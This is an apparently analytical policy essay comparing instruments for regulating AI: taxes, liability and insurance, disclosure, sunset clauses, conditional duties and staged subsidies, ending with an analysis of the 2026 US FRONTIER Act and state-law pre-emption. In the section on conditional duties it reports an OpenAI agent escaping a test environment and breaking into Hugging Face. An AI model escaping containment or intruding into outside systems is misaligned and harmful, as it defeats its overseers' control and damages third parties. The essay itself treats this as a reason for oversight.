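A tax best suits the harm from data centres' water and electricity use, because utilities already meter both. However, using a gallon of water does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one, so a single national rate will be too low in some places and too high in others. The tax may also lead companies to build data centres in places that charge less.

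A tax on tokens would do little against misuse. Suppose a fraudster's message costs half a cent, for 500 tokens at 10 dollars per million. If one message in 10,000 brings in 1,000 dollars, each message earns 10 cents on average. A 20 per cent tax adds a tenth of a cent, which the fraudster would hardly notice. The tax would matter much more to a charity that translates millions of documents on a small budget. A government could instead charge different rates in different sectors, as Acemoglu and Lensman propose for taxes on adoption, but it would need to know which sectors were the most dangerous.

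Faivre and Cen acknowledge the objections to a tax. It may slow useful innovation, and well-funded AI companies will lobby for exemptions. Companies may relabel their products or split themselves up to avoid the legal definitions of "AI" or "developer". They may also treat the tax as a fee that entitles them to continue. For privacy violations and discrimination, Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should set a price, since a price would imply that a company may violate people's rights if it pays enough.

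Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of very large models, but admit that this would not target particular harmful acts. Such a tax can raise money for safety research, but gives a company little reason to choose a safer model over an equally profitable dangerous one. The case for AI taxes is therefore strongest for local, measurable costs. There is little evidence from existing taxes, and even South Korea's well-known "robot tax" was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. One study that Faivre and Cen cite suggests that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

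### Liability and what a company can pay

Liability requires the least foresight because courts judge harm after it has happened. But they must establish who caused the harm and who could have prevented it. LawAI uses the legal idea of the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If a chatbot gives someone false medical advice, lawyers will disagree about whether that party is the developer that trained it, the company that offered it to patients, the platform that spread the advice, or the user who failed to check it.

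When a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has good reason to take the right amount of care. In Gans's model of two technologies, for example, liability came closest to the best result. But a company can't pay more than it owns, a limit the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem".

Suppose a developer has assets of 10 billion dollars, and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does 100 billion dollars of damage. A safety programme costing 300 million dollars would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. This would save society 500 million dollars on average, more than the programme costs. But the company can lose only its 10 billion in an accident, so the programme would save it just 50 million on average, and it skips the programme even though the law makes it fully liable.

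Compulsory insurance can help. If victims could collect at least 60 billion dollars from the company and its insurer together, the programme would save the company and insurer 300 million dollars between them and pay for itself. The insurer would have to check the company's safety and charge careful companies less, which is difficult for accidents that have never happened. Owners of American nuclear plants already share a compulsory pool of about 16 billion dollars. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the danger while they still can. Neither insurance nor extra damages would help after a disaster that left nobody to sue.

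Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that liability is enough. They compare AI companies with banks before the 2008 financial crisis, whose managers took excessive risks partly because their losses were limited. In an extension of their model, payments after the event narrow the gap between a company's interests and society's, but limited liability prevents them from eliminating it.

When the responsible company can't pay, victims look for someone else to sue. Vitek, a small American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of plastic for each implant. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices, as large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. A developer that feared lawsuits over every product built on its model might similarly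 refuse to supply small companies.

Liability also works badly for small harms to many people. If an AI pricing system overcharges ten million customers by $20 each, they lose $200 million in total, but few of them will hire a lawyer. LawAI adds that courts are slow and that many victims can't afford to sue.

### Disclosure duties

Officials can require companies to disclose what they know before anyone agrees on what a safe model is, as California's and New York's frontier AI laws do. Officials still need to know which facts to ask for, and they need staff who understand the answers.

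A company that has to report dangerous test results may decide not to run the test. Legislators can prevent this by requiring the test too, but then officials have to choose the test. Companies can also write safety frameworks so vaguely that they never break them.

The size of a penalty matters less than the chance of being caught, according to LawAI, so whistleblower protection and audits may deter more than higher fines. But very low fines deter little. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law. If reporting a problem would delay a release and cost the company $50 million, the fine alone gives it little reason to report.

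Disclosure often helps most by making other instruments work better. Courts can use incident reports as evidence of who knew what, and regulators can use test results to decide whether to raise or lower a limit.

### How rules have affected innovation

The most careful evidence that rules slow innovation comes from French labour law. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, share profits with staff and meet many other requirements. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used administrative records to study how these rules affect patenting. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below that size also innovate less in response to growing demand in their export markets, presumably because a successful invention might force them to expand past it.

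Using an economic model fitted to these data, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen estimate that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4 per cent. Only minor inventions declined. A firm that expects to pay the cost of crossing the limit has more reason to attempt an invention big enough to justify that cost. The drop near 50 employees is solid evidence, but the national figure also depends on the model's assumptions.

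AI laws contain similar cut-offs. California's heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a developer earning $480 million has some reason to stay below the cut-off. The effect is probably weaker here, because an AI company that hopes to triple its sales will not give up that growth to avoid publishing a safety framework. It could be stronger for a small firm deciding whether to train a model just above a computing threshold.

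The effect of the EU's privacy law on apps looks much larger. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared after the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They calculate that in the long run the law reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. Nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so fewer new apps also means fewer hits. But the store is worldwide, so it is hard to find similar apps that the law didn't affect, and changes to Google's own rules may explain part of the fall.

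Rules can also cause innovation. Until 1990, American law required new power plants to install equipment that removed a fixed share of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. David Popp found that inventors made this equipment cheaper to run, but he found little evidence that they made it remove more. Although the rule led to many patents, inventors gained nothing by exceeding the standard. In the 1990s plants could instead buy and sell permits to pollute, and newer inventions did remove more. An AI law that requires one particular safety test could likewise lead developers to make the test cheaper without making models safer. LawAI suggests that limits on chip exports may have pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop more efficient algorithms, though efficient methods would have been profitable anyway.

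There is much less evidence on AI rules themselves, and it is unsettled. Kreitmeir and Raschky's findings on Italy's ChatGPT block changed between versions of their paper. The first version, which covered more than 8,000 programmers, found that Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. A later version, which covered over 36,000, found that inexperienced Italians temporarily produced more and better work during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Most general AI laws are too new to study, and Colorado replaced its first one before it took effect.

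All of these studies measure the losses that rules cause and leave out most of the harm they prevent. The French study doesn't count what workers gain from a works council, and the app study doesn't put a value on privacy. Some of the apps that disappeared may have made their money by collecting personal data, and removing them would have been part of the law's purpose. If the United States had banned leaded petrol in 1926, a study of patents and fuel prices would probably have found that the ban hurt innovation. It would not have counted the 824 million IQ points that Americans went on to lose from leaded petrol. The studies can help a government reduce the losses from a rule, for example by avoiding sharp cut-offs, but they can't show whether the rule is worth having.

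### Matching instruments to harms

The table lists a suggested first instrument for each type of harm. A government will often need to combine instruments, since a model can cause several of these harms at once.

| Type of harm | Example | Instrument to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful whoever does it | Intimate images made without consent | Narrow ban | People turn to foreign or freely available tools |
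| Severe, irreversible and growing with capability | Help with building weapons | Licence or hard limit | Officials may set the limit in the wrong place, and computing thresholds age |
| Measurable cost that grows steadily with use | Strain on local electricity and water | Tax that varies by place | Data centres may move |
| Moderate damage to identifiable people | Faulty financial advice | Liability | Courts are slow and causes are hard to prove |
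| Damage larger than the company's assets | Major cyberattack | Safety rules and compulsory insurance | Insurers have little experience to base prices on |
| Violation of individual rights | Discrimination in hiring | Legal prohibition, with rights to an explanation and damages | No single victim can see the pattern |
| Poorly understood | Effects of chatbots on children | Disclosure and controlled trials | Harm continues while officials learn |

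## Writing rules and subsidies so that they can be corrected

A government will probably have to change whichever measure it tries first. Colorado and the EU both corrected their AI laws in a rush, shortly before the original rules were due to apply. Legislators can make corrections easier by settling in advance who may change a measure, when, and on what evidence.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock base their April 2026 essay on the assumptions that transformative AI might arrive within the next ten years and that nobody can say what it will be able to do or which rules will suit it. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to hire experts and learn to handle sensitive information securely.

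Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid burdensome rules for now and prepare to regulate quickly if the need becomes clear, an approach they call "radical optionality". In economics, "option value" is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The approach is radical because Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money on it.

| Measure | What the government gains | Main cost |
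|---|---|---|
| Duties to publish safety plans and report test results, later with audits | Early information and practice in using it | Companies' staff time; trade secrets may leak |
| Protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody broke a law | Information that companies might hold back | Some unfounded lawsuits |
| Sharing safety information among companies, agencies and allies | A faster joint response | More people hold sensitive information |
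| Government testing and support for independent testers | Its own view of what models can do | Public money |
| Security standards for model weights | Control over a model that only its developer holds | Security spending by companies |
| Better pay, faster hiring and a reserve of outside experts | People who can act in an emergency | Public money; conflicts of interest |
| Conditional rules and definitions that an agency can update | Rules that keep up with the technology | Less control by elected legislators |
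| No overriding of state laws until a federal rule exists | States can act when Congress does not | Companies may face differing state laws |

Winter and Bullock think these measures would hardly slow innovation. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. This estimate leaves out the cost of the tests that the email would report, but companies that already run those tests would have had little extra work.

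Their argument for nearly unlimited spending is weaker. They reason that so much is at stake that even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify a measure's cost many times over. But a government can't use this reasoning to choose between two measures, and the same few experts can't staff both. Comparing how much each measure improves the government's chance of acting in time is more useful. In the earlier comparison of a licence with a reporting duty, raising that chance from 40 to 60 per cent cuts the reporting duty's largest regret from 60 to 45. That is below the licence's 50, so better preparation is enough to change the choice from the licence to the reporting duty.

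### What can go wrong with powers in reserve

Officials may fail to act even when they have the power and information to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantial complaints about the fund manager Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008. It investigated more than once but never uncovered his fraud, which ended only when he ran out of money and confessed. An AI agency could likewise collect alarming reports for years without stopping a model.

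Officials may also abuse their powers. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously because of a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. To them, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave wider emergency powers off their list.

This leaves a gap in their plan, because even an agency with excellent staff and information would need legal authority to stop a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock expect a broad ban on state AI laws to be hard to reverse because only 27 bills became law in 2023. For the same reason, it is risky to rely on Congress to create a new power during an emergency.

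People who oppose any regulation can also support "building capacity" as long as it delays a decision. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, and that people will disagree about when. Legislators can reduce that disagreement by writing down what evidence would make them act and requiring the agency to report regularly on whether that evidence has appeared.

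### Sunset clauses and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The law's supporters then have to win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would have to win one to repeal it. Suppose 55 US senators support a law and 45 oppose it, and most bills need 60 votes. The opponents can't repeal the law, so it stays if it has no sunset clause. If it has one, the law ends because its supporters don't have the votes to renew it.

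Congress often renews expiring laws as a matter of routine. It created a temporary federal research tax credit in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. The closest precedent for a temporary freeze on state AI laws is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from introducing taxes on internet access for three years. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

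But an expiry date can also change a law. The US ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Congress made most of the temporary surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 permanent, but kept an expiry date for the power the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this collection in 2013. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress had to vote, and ended it in bulk form.

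A useful law can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown in autumn 2025. A draft AI bill from June 2026 would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

A review date is milder, because the law stays in force during the review. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that reviews required by law most often led to no change, while agencies' voluntary reviews led to action more often. Agencies probably chose to review rules they already suspected were faulty, so the comparison doesn't prove that compulsory reviews are useless.

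In Texas, a legislative commission reviews each state agency, usually every twelve years, and the agency closes unless legislators renew it. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies this way since 1977 and merged or transferred about 50 more, although many were small boards. Other states adopted similar laws in the late 1970s, but about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990, partly because the reviews took so much work.

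These selected cases can't show how often sunset clauses work, but they suggest that an expiry date achieves more when new evidence arrives before the vote. Drafters should therefore require an independent report about six months before the law expires, and also before any early extension. Virginia, for example, extended its data centre exemption ten years before it was due to end.

An expiry date can apply to a permission instead of a law. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Renewal would let officials reconsider one company without revisiting the law. But a judgment about a company's AI models may not stay valid for ten years.

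### Definitions that an agency can update

Winter and Bullock give two examples of definitions that became outdated. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital recorders for home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than 6 million dollars. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it shows that a capable model can cost far less than a fixed limit.

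An agency can change a definition much faster than a legislature can. But unelected officials then decide who has to comply, and start-ups can't be sure they will stay exempt. Companies will also lobby the agency, where fewer journalists are watching. Winter and Bullock suggest limiting the agency's authority and keeping it under the supervision of elected officials. A law could, for example, let the agency move a computing threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and require new legislation for anything outside that range.

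Legislators also have to choose the right thing to define. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office decide much of what makes a general-purpose model a systemic risk, but the Act itself ties the rules to models instead of companies. As a result, a firm that modifies an existing model often can't tell whether it has made a new one that brings its own duties.

### Duties that start after a test result or an incident

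A conditional duty starts when something specified happens. For example, a law could require outside testing from any developer that loses control of a model or has a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Other developers would have no extra work.

The trigger saves time because legislators have already agreed on the response. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress introduced several bills on AI security that month. Even a successful bill takes months to pass, while a duty already in law could have applied the same week.

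However, a test will also flag some harmless models. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. It flags about 4.5 dangerous models and 4.75 harmless ones, so in more than half of cases a company would have to comply needlessly. The first trigger should therefore lead to a minor requirement, such as a second test, and only a second trigger should restrict a release. An incident is harder to dispute than a test result, but by the time one triggers a rule, some harm may already have happened.

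### Staged subsidies and repayment

In 2017 Wisconsin promised the electronics manufacturer Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory with 13,000 jobs. The state paid only as the company hired and invested. Foxconn built far less than it had planned, and in 2021 the two sides cut the deal to $80 million for 1,454 jobs. Local governments had by then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land and roads, which they couldn't pay for gradually as the state did with the credits.

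Paying a subsidy in stages makes it less attractive to a company, which has to finance the work itself at first. If a government pays 100 million dollars in four yearly instalments instead of upfront, the money is worth about 83 million to a company with an 8 per cent discount rate. The government would have to promise about 121 million to offer the same incentive.

At a 4 per cent discount rate, those instalments cost the government about 110 million in today's money if the project succeeds, and about 57 million if the company gives up after two years. Staging is cheaper on average than paying 100 million at once if the chance of the company giving up halfway is above about 18 per cent. Staging therefore suits an untested AI project better than a fourth data centre from a company that has already built three.

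Repayment terms work only if the company still has money. The US government lost most of a $535 million loan to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. Tesla repaid its $465 million loan in 2013, and the government earned little beyond the interest. A lender that bears the full loss when companies fail needs a share of the profits from those that succeed. The CHIPS Act programme for semiconductor factories therefore makes large recipients return part of any profit far above their forecasts. However, a company can hide such profits in its accounts, and a high repayment rate weakens its incentive to earn them.

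### Paying for the evaluation in advance

Legislators should write funding for an evaluation into the measure itself, because later budgets may leave it out. One per cent of what Georgia's data centre exemption cost in fiscal 2025, about 4.7 million dollars, would pay for a detailed study every year. Evaluators also need data from before the measure begins. Howell's study of energy grants, for instance, relied on the rankings of losing applicants.

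An evaluation takes time and may be inconclusive. The agency that runs a programme has an interest in a favourable result, so the money for evaluating it should go to an auditor or university outside the agency. If officials introduce a measure in different regions at different times, the evaluator can compare regions that have it with regions that don't yet. The drawback is that some regions wait longer for the protection or subsidy.

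### Why investors and safety teams want stable rules

Every provision that makes a rule or subsidy easier to change also makes it less predictable. Congress repeatedly let its tax credit for wind power lapse before renewing it, and new installations fell by between 73 and 93 per cent in 2000, 2002 and 2004. Part of the fall came from developers who had rushed to finish before the deadline, so the credit itself mattered less than these figures suggest. But the swings were still a problem for manufacturers, which can't easily close and reopen a turbine factory every two years.

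Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis measured uncertainty about American policy by counting newspaper articles that mentioned it. In 2016 they estimated that investment falls by about 6 per cent after a rise in uncertainty as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12. Bad economic news can both raise uncertainty and lower investment, so the effect of uncertainty itself may be smaller.

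Safety work needs stability too. Suppose a firm could set up a laboratory for auditing AI models for 20 million dollars and earn 8 million a year from it after running costs. If the audits begin a year after the law passes and the law expires after three years, the firm earns back only 16 million. The law must last at least three and a half years for the firm to break even. Safety teams inside AI companies face a similar problem, because managers won't hire people for a test that may soon stop being compulsory.

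A government can meet both needs by keeping the basic duty permanent and changing only the details, on announced dates and with notice. For example, a law could require outside audits indefinitely while an agency revises the list of tests each year.

### Which bill is the "Frontier AI Act"?

In December 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel in Washington that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticising a provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act that would pre-empt, or override, state law for three years (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

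The three-year clause comes from the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. They later divided most of it into 11 bills and introduced the safety rules separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives no time limit for the pre-emption in the FRONTIER Act.

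| | June draft | July bill (FRONTIER Act) | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it overrides | Laws on how developers build AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only laws weaker than the federal one |
| How long | Three years unless renewed | No limit mentioned | Full text not released |
| Federal duties | Safety plans and audits every six months; these also expire after three years | Safety plans and yearly audits; continuing outside assessment of the largest developers | More incident reports and outside checks; orders to correct weak safeguards |
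| Status on 1 December 2026 | Split into separate bills | No House vote | Obernolte had not agreed to it |

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal duties in the June draft would expire. Fiefia's objection fits that draft, and in June he was one of 203 legislators from 42 states who signed a letter against its freeze (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its freeze has no end date, which should worry him more.

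House Republicans hope to pass the "summer" AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*. The Russian newspaper says the bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation 100 million dollars a year from 2027 to 2029. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports the same amount for the June draft, so Republicans appear to be aiming for the whole package, which would include the FRONTIER Act if Obernolte recombines the pieces.

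They have little time, because a bill that does not pass by 3 January dies with the old Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may go ahead with her own version without Obernolte. But any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. None of the three speakers on Fiefia's panel expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

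### What the July bill would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed private verifier to assess them continually. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, although nobody can reliably estimate either.

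The bill contains several of the devices above. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would review the rules for safety plans at least once a year, and would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods became obsolete. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification, prefers this to writing one testing method into the statute. The GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

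The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would need fresh findings. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could ask for a quick hearing. The export order of June 2026 gave Anthropic none of these protections. This part of the bill addresses much of Winter and Bullock's worry about abuse and provides the power that their plan lacks.

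### Possible mistakes in the bill

| Possible mistake | Who would bear it | What would reveal it | How officials could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duties are too weak and states can't add to them | People harmed by AI | Incidents at companies that followed their safety plans | Stricter federal rules for safety plans; otherwise a new law |
| The threshold misses a dangerous model | People harmed by AI | Tests of models below the threshold | Only by a new law |
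| The threshold covers harmless models | Developers and customers | Audits that find nothing year after year | The agency can raise it |
| The Secretary suspends a safe model | The developer and its customers | Tests and the hearing | Order expires or the Secretary lifts it |
| Officials wait until danger is imminent | People harmed by AI | Verifiers' reports of faults that remain unfixed | Only by a new law, if the developer refuses to act |

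The bill makes it much easier to correct excessive rules than inadequate ones. The clearest example is the threshold, which the under secretary must review at least every two years, with the aim of covering the models that present catastrophic risk, but may only raise. As training methods improve and dangerous models fall below the threshold, the under secretary would be required to cover them without having the power to do so.

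We can also use regret to compare versions of the pre-emption clause. A "ceiling" stops states from going further than federal law, while a "floor" allows stricter state laws. As before, the payoffs below are invented.

| Option | Payoff if federal duties are sufficient | Payoff if they are too weak | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with no end date | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Ceiling for three years | 95 | 50 | 30 |
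| Floor | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Ceiling only while federal rules are up to date | 92 | 70 | 10 |

On these numbers, the ceiling with no end date has the highest expected value if the chance that federal duties are too weak is below about 14 per cent. The conditional ceiling is best between about 14 and 55 per cent, the floor is best above that, and the three-year ceiling is never best.

Whether the floor or the three-year ceiling has the larger regret depends on how much differing state laws would cost. If those costs reduced the floor's first payoff from 80 to below 70, the floor would have the larger regret. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035, mostly because faster growth would raise tax revenue. The figure rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband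 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas the July bill overrides only a few kinds. California, New York and Illinois have fairly similar frontier laws, so a floor would probably cost developers little at present, though that could change if many more states passed their own.

### Changes that would lower the largest regret

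Congress could make the July bill easier to correct with a few changes:

- Start the pre-emption on the day the federal duties apply. Developers would have at least a year to publish their safety plans, and an earlier start could suspend California's duties before anything replaced them.
- State whether existing laws survive. The clause bars "new" obligations, but Trahan's summary says it is aimed at laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed.
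- Suspend the pre-emption if the under secretary misses a yearly review, or fails to close a gap within six months after an incident exposes it.
- Let the under secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it, within limits set by Congress.
- Let officials order a company to fix a serious fault before the danger is imminent. Fathom asks for this, and Trahan's outline includes it.

If Congress chooses a floor instead, it should define which state laws count as stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide that. A state might require audits twice as often but of half as many companies, and a court could call its law either stricter or weaker than the federal one. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by listing what states may tighten, such as audit frequency and reporting deadlines.

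Suspending the pre-emption also has a drawback, because companies could face state duties again after a federal office misses a deadline. Congress could give them 180 days' notice, the minimum the bill sets before a new threshold takes effect.
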